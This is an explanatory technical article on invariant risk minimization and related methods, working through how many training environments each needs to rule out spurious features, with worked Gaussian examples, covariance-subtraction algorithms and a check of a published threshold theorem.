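# How many training environments invariance-based learning needs to exclude spurious features

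## What are training environments, and what is invariance-based learning supposed to do with them?

Invariance-based learning is a family of machine-learning methods meant to make predictions that still hold when conditions change. These methods train on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and keep only the input features whose relation to the target (the quantity to predict) is the same in all of them. The hope is that a relation that holds in every hospital seen so far will also hold in the next one. The number of sources needed to justify that hope depends on the method and on the assumptions made about the data.

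### Cows, camels and environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so a neural network can reach a low training error by labelling green backgrounds as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach. This mistake can't be detected from the pooled training data, because the background does predict the animal there.

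Suppose, though, that the pictures come from two countries, and that cows stand on green in 80% of the cow pictures from the first and 90% from the second. The link between "green" and "cow" is strong in both countries but differs in strength, and that difference is the clue that a learner should ignore green. The link between the animal's shape and the word "cow" is presumably the same in both.

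An environment is one probability distribution over inputs and targets, such as the distribution for one country. Much of the literature calls this a domain. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) gives two practical cases. A diagnostic system trains on data from a few hospitals and then serves many others, and a traffic-scene system trains in some weather conditions and has to work in the rest. E is the number of training environments.

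Invariance-based learning requires a record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers commonly discard this information. For example, the NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, but the makers of the popular MNIST benchmark shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Randomly splitting a shuffled dataset in half does not recover the environments, because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable produces halves that differ, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that the method is supposed to find.

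A feature is invariant if its statistical relation to the target is the same in every environment. It is spurious if it predicts the target in training but its relation to the target can change between environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, use "environmental" instead of "spurious", on the grounds that when the target causes a feature, the correlation between them is real. "Spurious" is still commonly used for any feature whose relation to the target can change, regardless of what causes what. A spurious feature such as a background takes more than one number to describe, so theorists count spurious dimensions, written $d_s$.

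Similarly, a trained agent can learn a proxy objective, which is a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, "go to the green square" matches "go to the exit" as long as every exit is green.

### Average loss and worst-case loss

Ordinary training, which theorists call empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools the data and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss. Write $R^e(f)$ for the risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$, meaning its expected loss there. Invariance-based methods aim at the worst-case risk instead:

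$$R^{\text{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}} R^e(f)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all environments considered possible, including unobserved ones, and OOD stands for "out of distribution". A learner can measure its risk only in the training environments, so any guarantee about the worst case needs an assumption that relates the unseen environments to the training ones.

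Arjovsky and colleagues make this concrete with three variables, in what they call Example 1:

$$X_1 \leftarrow \text{Gaussian}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + \text{Gaussian}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \text{Gaussian}(0,1)$$

$X_1$ causes the target $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The learner must predict $Y$ from $X_1$ and $X_2$. One training environment has $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other has $\sigma^2 = 20$. A least-squares regression can use either variable or both, and the table gives the coefficients and the mean squared errors that follow from the same equations.

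| Variables used | Coefficients | At $\sigma^2 = 10$ | At $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Squared error at 10 and at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| $X_2$ | $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

Only the regression on $X_1$ has the same coefficient in every environment. The weight on $X_2$ changes because $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of a fixed size. When $Y$ varies more, the noise makes up a smaller share of the variation in $X_2$, so least squares gives $X_2$ more weight.

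The last column explains why ERM goes the wrong way. Using $X_2$ cuts the error by a factor of ten or more in both environments, so a method that looks only at average loss has every reason to use it. On equal amounts of data from the two environments ERM settles on roughly $0.06\,X_1 + 0.94\,X_2$. But $\mathcal{E}_{\text{all}}$ contains every environment that one can make by changing how $X_1$ and $X_2$ come about, or by varying the noise in $Y$ within a finite range. One of those environments fixes $X_2$ at a million. $Y$ is no different there from before, and the ERM predictor misses it by more than 900,000. Any predictor with a nonzero weight on $X_2$ has unbounded worst-case risk, while $\hat Y = X_1$ never does worse than the largest noise variance allowed. (The set leaves out environments that change how $Y$ depends on its causes. If those counted too, no method could promise anything.)

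Minimizing the largest error over the training environments does not fix this. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard regularity conditions, it amounts to minimizing a weighted average of the training errors, and minimizing any such average in Example 1 puts a large weight on $X_2$.

Ignoring $X_2$ makes predictions less accurate if the feared shift never comes. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a version of the cows and camels example in which 95% of the animals stand on their usual ground in one environment and 70% in the other. An invariant predictor ignores the background, which is better if the correlation has reversed completely but possibly worse if more than half of the animals are still on their usual ground. The argument for invariance therefore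 depends on caring about worst-case performance.

### The IRM objective

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, splits the predictor into two parts. A featurizer $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$ turns the features into a prediction (the name "classifier" stays even when the target is a number). IRM looks for a featurizer on top of which one and the same classifier is optimal in every training environment, and among those it takes the one with the lowest total risk:

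$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for all } e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$$

$\mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}$ is the set of training environments. Invariant causal prediction, an older method, searches among measured variables. IRM extends it to inputs such as pixels, where the useful variables are hidden and the featurizer has to find them.

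For the usual losses, the optimal classifier returns the average value of the target given the features. The constraint therefore requires this average to be the same in every environment, wherever the environments share feature values. It doesn't restrict how often each feature value occurs. In Example 1, $X_1$ spreads more widely in the second environment than in the first, so a method that required features to have the same distribution everywhere would discard $X_1$, the only variable worth keeping. Chen and colleagues study one kind of distribution-matching method, which compares the features only among examples with the same label.

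A featurizer that keeps nothing also satisfies the constraint, since predicting zero is then optimal in both environments of Example 1. The risk term rules out this featurizer because its squared errors are 20 and 40, compared with 10 and 20 for $X_1$. Rosenfeld and colleagues also exclude it by defining the target, the optimal invariant predictor, as the best predictor that uses all the invariant features and none of the spurious ones.

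Solving the problem as stated is hard, because checking the constraint for any one featurizer means solving another optimization problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a penalized version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier is reduced to a multiplier $w$ fixed at 1. The gradient measures how a small change in $w$ would affect the risk in environment $e$. If the gradient is zero and the loss is convex, $w = 1$ is optimal in that environment, so rescaling the predictions would not lower the risk. The penalty is zero when the gradient is zero in every training environment, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight in the objective.

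The predictor $0.952\,X_2$ is the least-squares choice for the first environment of Example 1, so its gradient there is zero. In the second environment, scaling the prediction up slightly would reduce the error, so the gradient is negative, about −1.81, and its square gives a penalty of about 3.3. The predictor $X_1$ has no penalty in either environment, but its errors total 30, compared with just under 2 for $0.952\,X_2$. So $\lambda$ has to exceed about 8.5 for IRMv1 to rank $X_1$ above even this one alternative.

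IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling a predictor would improve it, which is a weaker test than the name suggests. The all-zero predictor passes even where the average of $Y$ is not zero and a constant prediction would do better. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the risk term to rule out this case, but they left open whether other non-invariant predictors could get past both the risk term and the rescaling check. The objective is also non-convex, so training can stop at a poor solution. The theoretical results on IRM mostly set this problem aside and concern the objective's best solution, assuming it can be found.

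### Why the number of environments becomes the scarce quantity

A learner can fail because it has too few environments or because it has too little data from each. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues, like Rosenfeld and colleagues before them, assume unlimited data from every training environment. The learner then knows each of the E distributions exactly, so if it still cannot tell an invariant feature from a spurious one, either it has too few environments or the objective is at fault. Chen and colleagues define environment complexity as the number of training environments a method needs to find the optimal invariant predictor, given unlimited data from each. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) compare a related measure of their own, which counts distributions, to sample complexity in classical learning theory, which is the number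 of data points needed to learn one distribution.

The assumption of unlimited data is generous, because it makes two countries with 80% and 80.1% of their cows on green as informative as two with 80% and 90%. With finite data, the first pair is much less informative. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds that, for shifts induced by the label, the amount of data at which recovery sets in grows with the inverse square of the separation between environments, so environments half as far apart need four times the data. Once the environments are diverse enough, the error in the paper's model depends on the total number of samples, so doubling the samples from each existing environment helps as much as doubling the number of environments with the same number of samples in each. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (Zheng,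 2026) derives a data requirement for ordinary pooled training that falls as environments are added but never below a fixed floor. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its requirement comes from an upper bound on the error, which cannot show that less data would fail.

Even with unlimited data, the computation can take too long. Gu and colleagues consider a learner that has the exact covariances from two environments and must decide whether any non-empty set of the observed variables has the same nonzero regression coefficients in both. They prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is widely believed to be false. The problem remains hard even when the data determine a single right answer. Environment complexity therefore measures how many environments are needed for the data to contain the answer, but a practical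 method may still be unable to find it.

No method can have an environment complexity below two. As Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, observe, invariant and spurious features are indistinguishable in a single environment. Example 1 shows how the second environment helps. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a linear predictor with coefficient vector $v$ is invariant across a set of environments exactly when $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ in each of them. For the predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$ that condition works out as

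$$\sigma^2\,(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b) + b^2 = 0$$

With one value of $\sigma^2$, this is the equation of an ellipse, and every point on it passes, including the ordinary regression on both variables. A second value of $\sigma^2$ gives a second ellipse. Both equations can hold only if the bracket is zero, which forces $b = 0$ and leaves $a = 0$ or $a = 1$. The solution with $a = 0$ predicts zero for everything, while $a = 1$ gives $\hat Y = X_1$, which IRM picks because its error is lower. Two environments are therefore enough to remove the one spurious dimension in Example 1.

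## Why do linear methods need more environments than there are spurious dimensions?

In Example 1, a second environment was enough to remove the single spurious variable. Several spurious variables are harder to remove because a linear featurizer can combine them into a weighted sum. The sum can have the same relation to the target in every training environment even if none of the variables does on its own. Suppose green ground is a strong clue to cows in one country and a grey sky is a strong clue in another. A weighted sum of green and grey can then be an equally good clue in both. This sum satisfies the IRM constraint, so IRM can keep it.

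Each training environment gives one equation that the weights in such a sum must satisfy. A sum of $d_s$ spurious variables has $d_s$ weights, so the equations normally have a solution unless there are more than $d_s$ of them. This is why people say that each environment removes one degree of freedom. The number of environments required differs slightly between the published theorems.

### The 2019 theorem

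Arjovsky and colleagues gave the first count of how many environments IRM needs. In their setting, the target is $Y = Z_1 \cdot \gamma + \epsilon$, where $Z_1$ holds the invariant variables and the noise $\epsilon$ is independent of them. The learner observes only $X$, a list of $d$ numbers that mixes $Z_1$ linearly with other variables $Z_2$. $Z_2$ may be correlated with the noise in a way that changes between environments.

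Take a linear featurizer of rank $r$, meaning that its output has $r$ independent dimensions, and suppose that one regression on top of it is optimal in every training environment. Their Theorem 9 guarantees that this regression is also optimal in every possible environment if at least

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

training environments lie in what they call linear general position. With $d = 110$ and $r = 10$ this comes to $100 + 11 = 111$. (Their definition of general position has a strict inequality, which would make it 112.)

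The proof uses each environment's gradient at a candidate predictor, meaning the direction in which the squared error rises fastest. A featurizer of rank $r$ discards $d - r$ dimensions of the input. If the regression on top is optimal in an environment, that environment's gradient must lie within the discarded dimensions, since otherwise changing the regression weights would lower the error. Linear general position requires that, at every predictor other than the correct one, the gradients of the training environments span more than $d - r$ dimensions. These gradients cannot all lie within the discarded dimensions, so the regression can be optimal in every training environment only at the correct predictor.

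The extra $d/r$ environments are needed because the gradients must span enough dimensions at every wrong predictor at once. The wrong predictors form a $d$-dimensional family, and each environment beyond the first $d - r$ adds $r$ conditions that any shortfall must satisfy, so about $d/r$ extra environments rule out shortfalls throughout the family. Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that covariance matrices violating general position have measure zero, so a violation would have probability zero if the environments' covariances came from a continuous probability distribution over all covariance matrices.

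The number of environments the formula gives depends heavily on $r$, the rank of the featurizer. With $d = 110$, it gives 219 for rank 1 and 57 for rank 55. Arjovsky and colleagues considered this encouraging, because a featurizer of higher rank also discards less information. Rosenfeld and colleagues object that $r$ has no connection to the IRM objective. A user cannot choose a rank and expect training to find an invariant featurizer of that rank. IRMv1 even trains a featurizer with a single output. The same linear predictor can sometimes be rewritten with a featurizer of higher rank, but how high depends on the predictor that training finds. The theorem therefore assumes a featurizer of rank $r$ that satisfies the constraint, and it leaves open whether minimizing the objective produces one.

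Rosenfeld and colleagues also point out that $d$ counts input dimensions, which for images are pixels and far outnumber the underlying variables. This objection is easy to answer in the linear setting, because with unlimited data a learner can identify the subspace that the inputs occupy and project onto it first, which reduces $d$ to the number of invariant plus spurious dimensions. It is harder to answer the objection that the theorem gives a sufficient number of environments without showing that fewer would fail. In Example 1, where $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, the formula gives three environments, but two were sufficient. Arjovsky and colleagues themselves call the theorem pessimistic.

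### A Gaussian model with an exact threshold

Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore analyzed the solutions of the IRM objective itself, in a classification model simple enough to work out by hand. A label $y$ is $+1$ with a fixed probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. Environment $e$ then generates the features as

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

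Each feature is the label times a mean, plus Gaussian noise. The $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ have the same mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ everywhere. The $d_s$ spurious features $z_e$ have a mean and variance that depend on the environment. The learner sees a linear mixture of the two groups, from which both can be recovered. Any linear featurizer then has the form $A z_c + B z_e$, and it ignores the spurious features exactly when the matrix $B$ is zero.

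If a single feature has mean $y\,m$ and variance $s^2$ given the label $y$, the log-odds of the label are the feature times $2m/s^2$, plus a constant that depends only on $\eta$, so $2m/s^2$ is the optimal coefficient. The IRM constraint requires this coefficient to be the same in every training environment, so a spurious feature can satisfy it even when $m$ and $s^2$ vary, as long as they change in proportion.

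A weighted sum of spurious features, with weights given by a unit vector $p$, has mean $p^\top \mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. It satisfies the constraint if

$$p^\top \mu_e = \tilde\mu\,\sigma_e^2 \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

for some fixed number $\tilde\mu$. This is one linear equation per environment. If $E \le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, a solution with $\tilde\mu > 0$ always exists, and the coefficient is $2\tilde\mu$ everywhere.

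Theorem 5.1 of Rosenfeld and colleagues has two parts:

- If $E > d_s$, then under "mild non-degeneracy conditions" every linear featurizer that satisfies the constraint with a nonzero classifier has $B = 0$.
- If $E \le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, some featurizer with $d_s + 1 - E$ spurious dimensions satisfies the constraint, and its training risk is strictly lower than that of the optimal invariant predictor.

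The risk is lower because this featurizer keeps all the invariant features and adds an informative spurious one, and the classifier is optimal for that larger set. Minimizing the IRM objective therefore gives a predictor that uses spurious information. Corollary 5.2 combines the two parts to show that minimizing this objective yields the optimal invariant predictor if and only if $E > d_s$.

For example, suppose there are two spurious dimensions and two environments, with spurious means $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and variances 1 and 2. Neither spurious feature satisfies the constraint alone, since each is informative in one environment and useless in the other. But combining them with weights $p = (1, 2)/\sqrt{5}$ gives a feature that does. In the first environment, the combined feature has mean 0.447 and variance 1, so its optimal coefficient is $2 \times 0.447 / 1 = 0.894$. In the second, it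 has mean 0.894 and variance 2, so the optimal coefficient is the same, $2 \times 0.894 / 2 = 0.894$.

If the data also include one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, and the two labels are equally common, the optimal invariant predictor misclassifies 15.9% of cases in every environment. A predictor that also uses the combined spurious feature lowers the error to 13.7% in the first environment and 11.8% in the second. In a new environment with spurious mean $(-3, -3)$ and variance 1, the same predictor misclassifies 77% of cases.

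A third training environment with mean $(1, 1)$ and variance 1 removes the combined feature. The first two equations give $p_1 = \tilde\mu$ and $p_2 = 2\tilde\mu$, and the third requires $p_1 + p_2 = \tilde\mu$. All three hold only if $\tilde\mu = 0$, so $p$ is also zero and no purely spurious direction remains.

### What the remaining dimensions mean

With 100 spurious dimensions, a featurizer can keep 100 of them after one environment, 51 after fifty and 1 after a hundred. However, the classifier in the construction gives a nonzero weight to only one of the dimensions kept. The others are orthogonal to all the training means. A feature in such a direction has mean zero whatever the label, so it carries no information about the label in training, and its optimal coefficient is zero in every environment. The count $d_s + 1 - E$ therefore measures how much freedom the featurizer still has,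 not how strongly the final predictor relies on spurious features, and one remaining dimension can be enough for a large error.

The non-degeneracy conditions also matter more in practice than the word "mild" suggests. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that the exceptions have measure zero, as Arjovsky and colleagues did for their own conditions, so they are unlikely if the environments vary freely. They can arise, though, if a simulator makes the environments by changing only one setting. Suppose the spurious means are $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$, $(1, 2)$ and so on, all with variance 1. The first spurious feature then has the same relation to the label in every environment. A thousand such environments are no better than two, because we can't learn from them what happens when the first feature changes. Zhou and colleagues impose a comparable requirement in their linear-Gaussian model, a full-rank condition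 under which every nonzero spurious component shows up in some difference between environments.

The Gaussian model assumes that all spurious features in an environment have equal variance and are uncorrelated given the label. The failure below the threshold does not depend on this. Chen and colleagues give every environment its own covariance matrix $\Sigma_e$ and prove that, if $E \le d_s$ and the spurious means are linearly independent, there is still a nonzero vector $u$ with

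$$u^\top \Sigma_e\, u = u^\top \mu_e \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

The feature that $u$ defines is purely spurious but has the same optimal coefficient in every environment. Each equation describes an ellipsoid through the origin, like the ellipses in Example 1, so the origin is always a common point. Chen and colleagues use differential topology to show that the number of common points is even for almost all covariance matrices, so there must be another besides the origin. In Example 1 the other point was the correct predictor, but here every variable in the equations is spurious, so it is a feature that the method should reject.

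### A predictor with no invariant features at all

Lower training risk could in principle come from a tiny amount of spurious information, which would do little harm. Theorem 5.3 of Rosenfeld and colleagues addresses this possibility. For $E \le d_s$ and linearly independent means, they construct a predictor that satisfies the constraint, uses only spurious features, and still makes fewer errors than the optimal invariant predictor in every environment where

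$$\sigma_e\,\tilde\mu > \frac{\|\mu_c\|}{\sigma_c}$$

A second condition, on the balance of the labels, always holds when the two labels are equally common. The inequality compares how far apart the two labels are, in units of the noise, in the purely spurious feature (left side) and in the invariant features taken together (right side).

In the example with two environments, the left side is 0.447 in the first and 0.632 in the second. The purely spurious predictor has error rates of 32.7% and 26.4%, both higher than that of an invariant feature with a separation of 1. Its error would be lower in both environments than that of invariant features with a separation below 0.447.

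With two environments in two dimensions, the construction leaves no choice of $p$. When $E$ is much smaller than $d_s$, there are many solutions, and the best can be far more informative. In random draws by Rosenfeld and colleagues with spurious variance 1, the spurious predictor kept its advantage until $E$ reached roughly $d_s - d_c$. With 100 spurious and 10 invariant dimensions, that would be about 90 environments.

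Theorem 5.3 shows that the spurious part of a solution can be more informative in training than the invariant part, so low training risk and a satisfied constraint are not evidence that the solution relies little on spurious features. The theorem does not imply that IRM would return the purely spurious predictor, because a predictor that also uses the invariant features has even lower risk.

### Rival objectives

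Risk extrapolation uses a different penalty but has the same problem. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) introduced the method, which favours predictors whose risk is equal across the training environments. One version penalizes the variance of the risks, and Rosenfeld and colleagues extend both of their linear results to it. If $E \le d_s$, the spurious means are linearly independent, and the spurious variance is the same in every environment, then the feature constructed for Theorem 5.1 has the same distribution given the label in every environment. The predictor that uses this feature therefore has equal risk across environments and zero penalty, so no penalty weight makes the optimal invariant predictor score better.

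That construction fails when the variances are unequal, but a different weighted sum can still have equal error rates across environments. Its mean must change in proportion to its standard deviation instead of its variance. In the example with means $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and variances 1 and 2, the direction $(1, \sqrt{2})/\sqrt{3}$ has a separation of 0.577 and an error rate of 28.2% in both environments. If the labels are equally common and the risk is the error rate, this direction scores better under the risk-variance objective than any invariant features with a separation below 0.577.

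The guarantee for risk extrapolation also requires more interventions as variables are added. Theorem 1 of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* assumes a linear causal system and three distinct interventions on each input variable, where an intervention sets the variable from outside. If each environment has only one intervention, ten variables require thirty environments.

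Wang and colleagues also derive a linear requirement, but with a different method. They look for the spurious subspace directly, by comparing the average features of a class across environments. $E$ environments provide $E - 1$ independent differences between averages, and these must span all $d_s$ spurious dimensions, so the method needs $d_s + 1$ environments. If there are $k$ classes whose averages shift independently, each environment after the first provides $k$ differences, and the requirement falls to $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$. Methods that also compare covariances get more information from each environment.

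### Is one environment more than $d_s$ really enough?

The first part of Theorem 5.1 puts the threshold for success at $E = d_s + 1$. The following calculation, which is not from the paper, checks that threshold.

Suppose there is one invariant feature, with mean 1 and variance 1, and one spurious feature, so $d_s = 1$. There are two environments. The spurious feature has mean 1 and variance 1 in the first, and mean 2 and variance 3 in the second. Since $E = 2 > d_s$, the theorem appears to apply. Now consider the single feature $(1 + \sqrt{2})\,z_c + z_e$.

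| Environment | Spurious mean and variance | Mean of the combined feature | Variance of the combined feature | Optimal coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 1 | $2 + \sqrt{2} \approx 3.414$ | $4 + 2\sqrt{2} \approx 6.828$ | 1 |
| Second | 2 and 3 | $3 + \sqrt{2} \approx 4.414$ | $6 + 2\sqrt{2} \approx 8.828$ | 1 |

The coefficient is 1 in both environments, so the feature satisfies the IRM constraint even though it uses $z_e$. When the two labels are equally common, its error rates are 9.6% and 6.9%, compared with 15.9% for the optimal invariant predictor. Its logistic risk is also lower, because the two labels are further apart. IRM therefore ranks it above the optimal invariant predictor, contrary to Corollary 5.2 as worded. In a new environment with spurious mean $-5$ and variance 1, the feature misclassifies 84% of cases.

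Whether this contradicts the theorem depends on the non-degeneracy conditions, which Rosenfeld and colleagues state in their appendix. Write the spurious mean of environment $e$ as a linear combination of the other environments' means, with coefficients $\alpha_i$. Condition (9) requires that the coefficients do not sum to 1. Condition (10) requires that the ratio

$$\frac{\sigma_e^2 - \sum_i \alpha_i \sigma_i^2}{1 - \sum_i \alpha_i}$$

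differs between at least two environments. In the example, the second mean is 2 times the first, and the first is half the second. The coefficients are 2 and 1/2, so condition (9) holds. The ratio is $(3 - 2)/(1 - 2) = -1$ for the second environment and $(1 - 1.5)/(1 - 0.5) = -1$ for the first. Condition (10) fails, so the conditions do exclude the example and the theorem survives as a formal statement.

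But condition (10) fails for every set of exactly $d_s + 1$ environments that satisfies condition (9). The spurious means of such a set satisfy only one linear relation, up to scaling, say $\sum_i c_i \mu_i = 0$. Solving that relation for any one of the means and substituting into the ratio gives the same value, $\sum_i c_i \sigma_i^2 / \sum_i c_i$. The ratio therefore can't differ between environments, so the first part of the theorem never applies at $E = d_s + 1$. That part relies on Lemma C.3, whose proof uses condition (10). The proof arrives at an equation between two fixed vectors, with the ratio as a multiplier, and concludes that both vectors are zero because the multiplier takes two different values, which it can't do with $d_s + 1$ environments.

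Condition (9) also has to be read as covering only combinations of $d_s$ other means, which are the ones the proof uses. Both conditions can then hold with $d_s + 2$ or more environments. If condition (9) covered every way of writing one mean in terms of the others, it would fail for all sets of $d_s + 2$ or more environments, because some combination would always have coefficients that sum to 1.

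A short derivation shows where the extra environment comes from. Scale a predictor $a^\top z_c + b^\top z_e$ so that its optimal coefficient is 1. For $b \neq 0$, the IRM constraint then becomes

$$\sigma_e^2 = \rho + q^\top \mu_e, \qquad q = \frac{2b}{\|b\|^2}, \qquad \rho = \frac{2a^\top \mu_c - \sigma_c^2 \|a\|^2}{\|b\|^2}$$

In words, the spurious variance must equal a constant plus a linear function of the spurious mean, across all training environments. A purely spurious feature has $a = 0$ and therefore $\rho = 0$, so only the $d_s$ entries of $q$ can be adjusted, which is normally enough to fit up to $d_s$ environments. If the feature also includes invariant information, $\rho$ can be adjusted too, and the resulting $d_s + 1$ adjustable numbers can sometimes fit one more environment. With $d_s + 2$ environments and freely varying means and variances, there is normally no fit, and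 every predictor that satisfies the constraint ignores the spurious features.

With exactly $d_s + 1$ environments, whether a linear method excludes the spurious features depends on the parameters. In the failing example, the fit is $\rho = -1$ and $q = 2$. Whenever $\rho$ is negative and $q$ is nonzero, a mixed feature satisfies the constraint and has lower training risk than the optimal invariant predictor. The failure persists under small changes to the means and variances because $\rho$ stays negative. If the spurious variance is the same in every environment, $q$ must be zero. No finite $b$ corresponds to that, so $d_s + 1$ environments are enough.

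The earlier example with three environments and two spurious dimensions is also safe in most cases. Its fit is $\rho = 2$ and $q = (-1, 0)$, and a matching mixed feature exists only if $\|\mu_c\|^2/\sigma_c^2$ is at least 8. Invariant features that strong would already classify more than 99.7% of cases correctly. This variation may be why IRM improves as soon as $E$ passes $d_s$ in the simulations by Rosenfeld and colleagues.

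The resulting counts compare as follows, with $r$ in the 2019 formula set to the number of invariant dimensions.

| Count | 1 invariant and 1 spurious dimension | 10 invariant and 100 spurious dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 formula, $d - r + d/r$ | 3 | 111 |
| Theorem 5.1 as worded, $d_s + 1$ | 2 | 101 |
| Corrected for mixed features, $d_s + 2$ | 3 | 102 |

The 2019 formula gives three environments for the case in which two fail, although it concerns regression, not classification. The correction adds one environment to the number required, which still grows linearly with the number of spurious dimensions. The addition is proportionally largest when there are few spurious dimensions, which is also when someone might hope to manage with two environments.

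A similar pattern occurs when a method selects among measured variables instead of forming weighted sums. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) includes a synthetic example with two candidate variables, and only the first is invariant across all three environments. In the first two environments, both the first variable alone and the pair together have an invariant relation to the target, so the method's posterior (the probability it assigns to each candidate set after seeing the data) has two peaks. Adding the third environment concentrates the posterior on the first variable alone.

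## Which stronger assumptions let a few environments suffice?

IRM uses one equation from each environment, although unlimited data provides far more information. Within each class, the covariance matrix of 100 spurious features has 5,050 distinct entries, and every environment supplies a new matrix. A method that compares whole covariance matrices can therefore work with far fewer environments than IRM, but it must assume that the covariance of the invariant features is the same in every environment and that the covariance of the spurious features varies.

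### Subtracting one covariance matrix from another

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, work in the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues. Write the inputs in that model as $x = A z_c + B z_e$, where $A$ and $B$ are fixed mixing matrices. Their algorithm ISR-Cov (ISR stands for invariant-feature subspace recovery) computes the covariance of the inputs with label +1 in two environments and subtracts one from the other:

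$$\Sigma_1 - \Sigma_2 = (\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)\, B B^\top$$

The invariant features contribute $\sigma_c^2 A A^\top$ to both matrices, so subtracting one matrix from the other leaves only the spurious block. ISR-Cov then finds the directions in which this difference is zero, projects the inputs onto them, and trains an ordinary classifier on the result.

The earlier example with two environments and two spurious dimensions shows what this gains. The spurious variances there are 1 and 2, and the single invariant feature has variance 1 in both environments. Call the spurious features $s_1$ and $s_2$, and suppose that the learner sees only the mixtures $x_1 = z_c + s_1$, $x_2 = s_1$ and $x_3 = s_2$. Subtracting the first environment's covariance from the second's gives

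$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of the difference are 2, 1 and 0. The direction with eigenvalue 0 is $(1, -1, 0)$, which gives the feature $x_1 - x_2 = z_c$. A classifier trained on this feature misclassifies 15.9% of cases in every environment, including the new one where a predictor that satisfied the IRM constraint misclassified 77%.

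Two environments would be enough even with a million spurious dimensions, because the model gives all the spurious features in an environment the same variance. Changing that one number changes the variance of every spurious feature. A linear method needs many environments to get $d_s$ independent changes, but with a shared variance, two environments provide them. If only the variance of $s_1$ had risen to 2 while that of $s_2$ stayed at 1, the difference between the covariance matrices would have a second zero eigenvalue, and ISR-Cov would keep $s_2$ along with $z_c$. In general, the difference between the two spurious covariance matrices must have full rank.

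If the two spurious variances are equal, the difference is zero and every direction looks invariant. Wang and colleagues point out that nearly equal variances are also a problem with finite data, because sampling noise can be larger than the gap between them. For variances of 1 and 1.01, the nonzero eigenvalues are about 0.01. With 10,000 examples of the class from each environment, the difference between two estimated variances has a standard error of about 0.02, twice the true difference. In practice, Wang and colleagues therefore use a more robust version that repeats the subtraction over many pairs of environments and looks for the subspace on which the pairs agree. This version uses more than two environments whenever they are available.

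Chen and colleagues describe nearly the same algorithm in an appendix, for a model with less regular covariances, and they prove that two environments are enough there too. They nevertheless call it "extremely brittle" and don't recommend it. One weakness is easy to reproduce. Both models assume that invariant and spurious features are uncorrelated once the label is known. Take one feature of each kind, with a covariance of 0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, while the spurious variance rises from 1 to 2. The difference is

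$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has no zero eigenvalue, although the distribution of the invariant feature has not changed at all. If the algorithm keeps the direction with the eigenvalue closest to zero, it gets $z_c - 0.41\,s$, which uses the spurious feature.

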